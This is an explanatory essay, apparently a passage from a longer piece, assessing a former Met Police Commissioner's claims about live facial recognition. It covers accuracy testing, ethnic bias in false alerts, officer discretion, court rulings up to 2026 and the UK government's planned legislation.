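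A better test came three years later from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, which the Met and South Wales Police had commissioned to study their systems. The forces already knew from NIST that the algorithm performed well and wanted to know how it did in operational conditions, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The study used a "black box" method, which measures what a system does without examining its code, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) explains. About 400 volunteers acted as the wanted people, and NPL counted how often the system recognised them and how often it flagged somebody else.

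The National Physical Laboratory (2023) found that the results depended on the threshold:

- At 0.64 or above, the system raised no false alerts in the test.
- At 0.60, it found 89 per cent of the volunteers and wrongly flagged about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. The differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant.
- At lower thresholds, it wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often than others.

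Tony Mansfield, who presented the work to a parliamentary committee, said he believed the police did not use the lower thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The Met had used a threshold of 0.55 throughout the trials the Essex researchers watched, but it was using older software then, and the scores may not be comparable.

These results cannot show that Dick was right in 2020, because NPL began testing in 2022 and used NeoFace V4 with the HD5 face detector. The trials had mostly used an earlier version, NeoFace M20, and the Met had since moved to another algorithm for its operational deployments. Computer Weekly noted that civil society groups still expected the police to use the technology in a discriminatory way, however accurate the software was.

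In 2025, Fussey argued that the NPL test had produced too few false alerts at the Met's setting to support the claim that the system treated ethnic groups equally. This is a serious problem because a test with so few false alerts will often miss a real difference between groups.

In the Met's figures for the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which makes the question harder to dismiss. Ten is a small number, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Even if 40 per cent of the people passing the cameras had been Black, and false alerts had fallen on passers-by at random, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black was only about one in 80.

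The algorithm may not be the only cause of the disparity. Fussey and Murray noted that facial recognition is more likely to confuse two people from the same demographic group. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, Black passers-by will face more false alerts even with software that is equally accurate for everyone. False alerts affected only ten people in three million, so the harm is now small, but the record does not support Dick's flat denial of ethnic bias.

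### Whether officers really decided

Dick said that human officers would always make the final decision to intervene. This was true, and the Essex researchers heard officers being told so in every briefing they attended. Officers also used their discretion, rejecting 16 of the 42 alerts.

Officers were slow to learn to overrule the software. At Stratford in 2018 they accepted all five alerts they could act on, and all five turned out to be wrong. Nobody overruled the software until midway through the next deployment, in Soho. Some briefings probably encouraged this trust. One officer told colleagues that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded".

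Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene". Staff in the van sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street before deciding whether the match was credible, and officers tried to stop the person every time. When the staff in the van disagreed during the second Romford deployment, the policy was to intervene. Officers with handheld devices often overruled a decision in the van to leave someone alone, but never a decision to stop them. Their devices also showed possible matches that scored below the threshold. On at least five occasions that day, officers on the street made the decisive choice to stop someone, and they were right twice.

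Dick's assurance was therefore accurate but less comforting than it sounded. Officers caught some of the software's errors, but most of the people they chose to stop had still been misidentified.

### Openness and public support

Dick described the Met as a force "that is open to your scrutiny", Professional Security reported. There was a good deal of truth in this by 2020. The Met had let Fussey and Murray into its control rooms and planning meetings, and refused none of their interview requests. It had also published data protection assessments that it was not legally required to publish, and had shown politicians who opposed LFR around the control room.

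But the openness came late, since the Met did not launch its website about the trials until July 2018, after five deployments. The force spoke of "community reassurance" at Stratford based on an assessment that its planners had compiled from police statistics and intelligence, without asking local people. It also declined to respond to a draft of the Essex report, then attacked the findings when they came out.

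On 11 February, the day of the first operational deployment, it emerged that the Met's equality assessment wrongly said that Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, "supported the concept of LFR". He replied publicly that he had always wanted legislation, and that Parliament should decide whether the police ought to use the technology at all. The Met corrected the document (Thompson, 2020, *MPS called up on false claim of LFR support*). This was the second time the force had misdescribed his position. It had earlier claimed that he monitored and regulated LFR, but his office told the Essex researchers that both were outside his legal remit.

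The same assessment shows that the Met wrote to its staff associations on 14 January, ten days before it announced the rollout, and went ahead without replies from its Black, Sikh and trans officers' groups. The Met still listed those replies as awaited when it revised the assessment in June or later.

Dick had better evidence for her claims about what the public wanted. The Met cited a survey for the Information Commissioner's Office in which 82 per cent of 2,202 adults accepted police use of LFR. A smaller majority, 60 per cent, accepted scanning everyone in a crowd to find one person, the practice the critics objected to most, and 58 per cent accepted being stopped by mistake.

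Support was lower among Londoners, with 57 per cent of the 1,092 people in the London Policing Ethics Panel's survey finding police use of LFR acceptable. The figure rose to 83 per cent for finding serious offenders, but fell to 55 per cent for minor crimes and below half for nuisance behaviour. Much of the public support therefore depended on limiting LFR to serious crime, a limit that Dick had described but the Met's rules did not impose.

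Among Londoners in the same survey, 63 per cent of Black respondents, 56 per cent of Asian respondents and 55 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 opposed police use of LFR. The Met reported these figures in its equality assessment but gave only the overall results in its data protection assessment. By 2026, the Met put support among Londoners at around 80 per cent. Opinion may well have moved towards Dick's view, although surveys that ask different questions are hard to compare.

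## Has the law she asked for been made?

Parliament has not passed the law Dick asked for. In her February 2020 speech, she called for an "enabling legislative framework" and welcomed the Conservatives' promise of a strict one, but the party left office in July 2024 without passing a law on live facial recognition. The Labour government intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which had still not reached Parliament on 17 November 2026, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). Since the speech, the Met has written most of the detailed rules itself, and the courts have decided whether such rules are clear enough.

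### The ruling the Met relied on

When Dick spoke, no Act of Parliament dealt specifically with live facial recognition. The Met relied on common law, which is law developed through judges' decisions, and on the High Court's 2019 ruling in favour of South Wales Police. Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarised that ruling when they decided a later challenge to the Met, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

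The 2019 judges accepted that LFR interferes with private life, even when the software discards a person's data almost at once, because it extracts unique biometric information from their face. But they found that the police already had the power to make reasonable use of photographs to prevent and detect crime, and that the Data Protection Act 2018, a government code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies limited that power sufficiently. They thought it neither necessary nor practical for the rules to specify which offences could put someone on a watchlist.

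### What the Court of Appeal changed

In August 2020, less than six months after the lecture, the Court of Appeal overturned much of that ruling. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the legal basis must consist of rules that people can find and whose consequences they can foresee. Those rules must not leave so much discretion that the outcome depends entirely on the officer's will.

South Wales Police failed this test on who could be on a watchlist and on where the cameras could go. The judges accepted categories such as people suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant, but found "other persons where intelligence is required" too uncertain and subjective. None of the force's documents gave criteria for choosing locations. By failing to check adequately for bias, the force also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to avoiding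 discrimination.

The appeal judges did not accept all of Bridges's arguments. They agreed with the High Court that the interference with his private life was proportionate, because a scan has a negligible effect on someone who is not on the watchlist and is not stopped. They added that scanning many other people did not give this effect more weight. Their reasoning is close to Dick's comparison of one scan with one stabbing, and it gives surprisingly little weight to the size of the crowd. The Met's current policy is more demanding, because it makes a deployment harder to justify the more people it affects.

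The ruling did not oblige the Met to stop using live facial recognition, because it concerned another force's policies. It did not require an Act of Parliament either, since a force's local policies could supply the missing rules. But the Met lost the precedent that Ephgrave had called a "strong legal mandate", and it could no longer easily rely on the High Court's tolerance of watchlist entries for intelligence purposes.

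The appeal ruling probably also reduced the pressure for legislation, because a force could now fix its legal problems by writing better rules for itself. Dick had wanted someone other than the police to set the limits, but the court only required the police to set them more clearly.

### How the Met rewrote its rules

The Met's earlier policies stayed in force until September 2024. By then a mistaken stop had led to a court case. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

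The Met decided about three weeks later to review its policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch sued in May. The Met accepted that parts of its documents were unclear and could make its approach look more permissive than it intended. It later settled the claim about the old policy and paid Thompson. The case therefore did not establish whether the Met had used LFR lawfully before September 2024, including when Dick was Commissioner.

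The new policy allows LFR in only three situations:

- in small areas, about 300 to 500 metres across, where crime or its rate of increase is in the top quarter for the local policing area, or where missing people are likely to be
- to protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event when intelligence indicates a likely threat to safety
- where specific intelligence indicates that a particular person eligible for a watchlist is likely to be

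An officer must authorise each deployment after considering whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the cameras might deter people from protesting or worshipping. The officer must also treat places such as clinics and polling stations as inherently sensitive.

These rules define who can be put on a watchlist and where the cameras can be used far more precisely than the South Wales documents did, but they are still broad. In a crime hotspot, the watchlist can include people suspected of theft, drug or immigration offences if those are among the main types of offending there. The Met therefore did not adopt the limit to serious crime that Dick had described. Its watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, at least four times the maximum the force had announced in January 2020.

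### The 2026 judgment

Thompson and Carlo also challenged the new policy. They accepted that the police had the power to use LFR, but argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use it. They said it therefore failed to meet the Convention's requirement that interference with private life, free expression and assembly be governed by clear law.

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, calculated for them that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85 per cent of the Met's area. After the Met criticised his method, he also calculated a figure of 62 per cent. The rules can cover much more than the worst quarter of places because an area also qualifies if crime is rising fast there, and because the cameras can stand on access routes about 300 metres away.

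The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, had taken the view in 2025 that the Met's use of LFR was unlawful, and it intervened in the case. Its witness, Angharad Davies, said that responsible use could help to prevent and tackle crime, but that clear rules were essential. The Commission argued that technological developments since Bridges had made LFR more intrusive. If so, the rules also had to be more precise, because the courts require more precise law for more serious intrusions.

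The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, found that the policy's limits on why, where and against whom the police could use LFR together prevented arbitrary decisions. The claimants had objected that officers could identify a hotspot from "operational experience". The judges took this to mean the Met's collective, evidence-based knowledge of crime in London rather than one officer's hunch. They were also not persuaded that LFR had become significantly more intrusive since Bridges.

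The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, because a power can be broad without being arbitrary. That is sound law, and the claimants had chosen not to argue that the policy was disproportionate. But whether the police should be able to put these cameras in most of London is the sort of question that Dick thought Parliament should answer.

The judgment outweighs the Commission's opinion on whether the policy is clear enough. But it settles less than Rowley suggested when he said, in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, that it confirmed the force was using LFR "responsibly and with care". The judges stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. They heard no challenge under the equality duty and, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), no freestanding legal challenge on discrimination. Page (2026),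 in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also thought the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

One of those questions was about permanent cameras. The Met had recently installed some in Croydon, in south London, and the claimants asked the judges to consider where such systems might lead. The judges declined because they thought doing so would involve speculation.

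### The government changes course

By the time of the judgment, the government had decided that it wanted a specific law. The Home Office opened a public consultation on 4 December 2025, and its *Options assessment* cited the Bridges appeal as part of the case for legislating. When Computer Weekly asked the Home Office why it now thought a specific framework was necessary, the department denied that its view had changed and pointed to a parliamentary debate in November 2024. The debate is weak support for that denial, because the policing minister, Diana Johnson, promised only "a programme of engagement" in it.

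Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) called the consultation "especially urgent", since facial recognition had spread across police forces and private companies without specific legislation. Asress Gikay, a Brunel legal scholar who opposes a complete ban, recommended in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that Parliament set general rules, safeguards and oversight in an Act. To keep the law agile, Parliament would leave the details of particular uses to secondary legislation, which ministers can change more quickly.

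In May 2026 the government included the plan in the King's Speech, which lists the laws it intends to introduce. The Police Reform Bill would make clear "when use of these technologies can be justified" and create a single regulator, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Liberty (2026), which had long sought the commitment, welcomed it, but its director, Akiko Hart, said the safeguards should have been in place before the cameras appeared on any high street.

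### Rowley expands before the law arrives

On 24 June 2026, Rowley announced that the Met would make fixed LFR cameras "mainstream" in central London and intended to extend them across the city the following year. The force would be able to move the cameras between crime hotspots. In the trial they had operated only while officers were present, which makes them less like constant surveillance than the word "fixed" suggests. The plan still went further than the van outside Stratford station that Dick had defended.

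Rowley and Dick both thought that existing law gave the police a sound basis for LFR and that most Londoners were on their side. But Dick presented legislation as a way to win the country's support, whereas Rowley listed it among the barriers to progress. He called the existing framework "robust", citing the Human Rights Act, data protection law and at least five regulators and commissioners.

His objection that Parliament is too slow to legislate for every new tool does not apply to Gikay's layered approach, which would let the detailed rules change without a new Act each time. Rowley had also been more open to legislation in April, when he responded to the court's judgment by asking the government and Parliament to keep enabling the technology without over-regulating it. Dick wanted much the same kind of law in that respect, but unlike Rowley she pressed for one.

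Liberty called on the Met to pause its use of "powerful new surveillance tools" until the government had set out its framework and others had properly scrutinised it. Liberty's spokesperson credited Rowley with saying there should be strong, future-proofed legislation, but the published text of his speech contains no call for it.

Big Brother Watch (2026) had responded to the news a day earlier. Jack Coulson, its head of advocacy, called the fixed cameras an "alarming escalation" and accused the police of "rushing ahead" under their own rules when legislation was due in the autumn. He wanted the Met to stop "until, at least, Parliament has spoken". Critics had asked Dick for something similar in 2020, but nobody could then say when Parliament would act, and a pause might have lasted for years. By June 2026 the government had promised a bill, so the Met would have given up less by waiting.

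### What the government now proposes

The Home Office had said it would respond to the consultation within 12 weeks, but it responded on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after the consultation closed. According to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the new law will give specific powers and duties to the police and other public bodies that use these technologies, and will help forces adopt new ones. This is much what Dick meant by an "enabling" framework.

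The law will bring firmer controls than the police have now. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a statutory code of practice, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. It also described the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system", which is hard to reconcile with Rowley's description of the framework as "robust".

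The planned limit on where police can use LFR may be weak, though much will depend on the wording of the bill. The department wants the law to make clear that forces can use LFR only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". In 2019, Bridges's lawyers argued that police should need a reasonable suspicion or "real probability" that the people sought might be there, but the courts did not think human rights law required this. "Could be present" is a much lower standard, since wanted people could be present in almost any busy part of London.

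William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals but thought they lacked detail in key areas. He asked which safeguards would be in the Act itself and which only in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new watchdog would have enough resources. The division between Act and code matters especially for Dick's request, because Parliament will have decided little if the Act leaves the main limits to a code the government writes later.

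Meanwhile, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry on 25 November (*New inquiry*, 2026) into how police forces use new technologies, including LFR, and whether these technologies deliver the intended benefits. Two days later, the campaign group Privacy International (2026) drew attention to another Met trial, in which 100 officers will spend six months using facial recognition on their phones to identify people on the spot.
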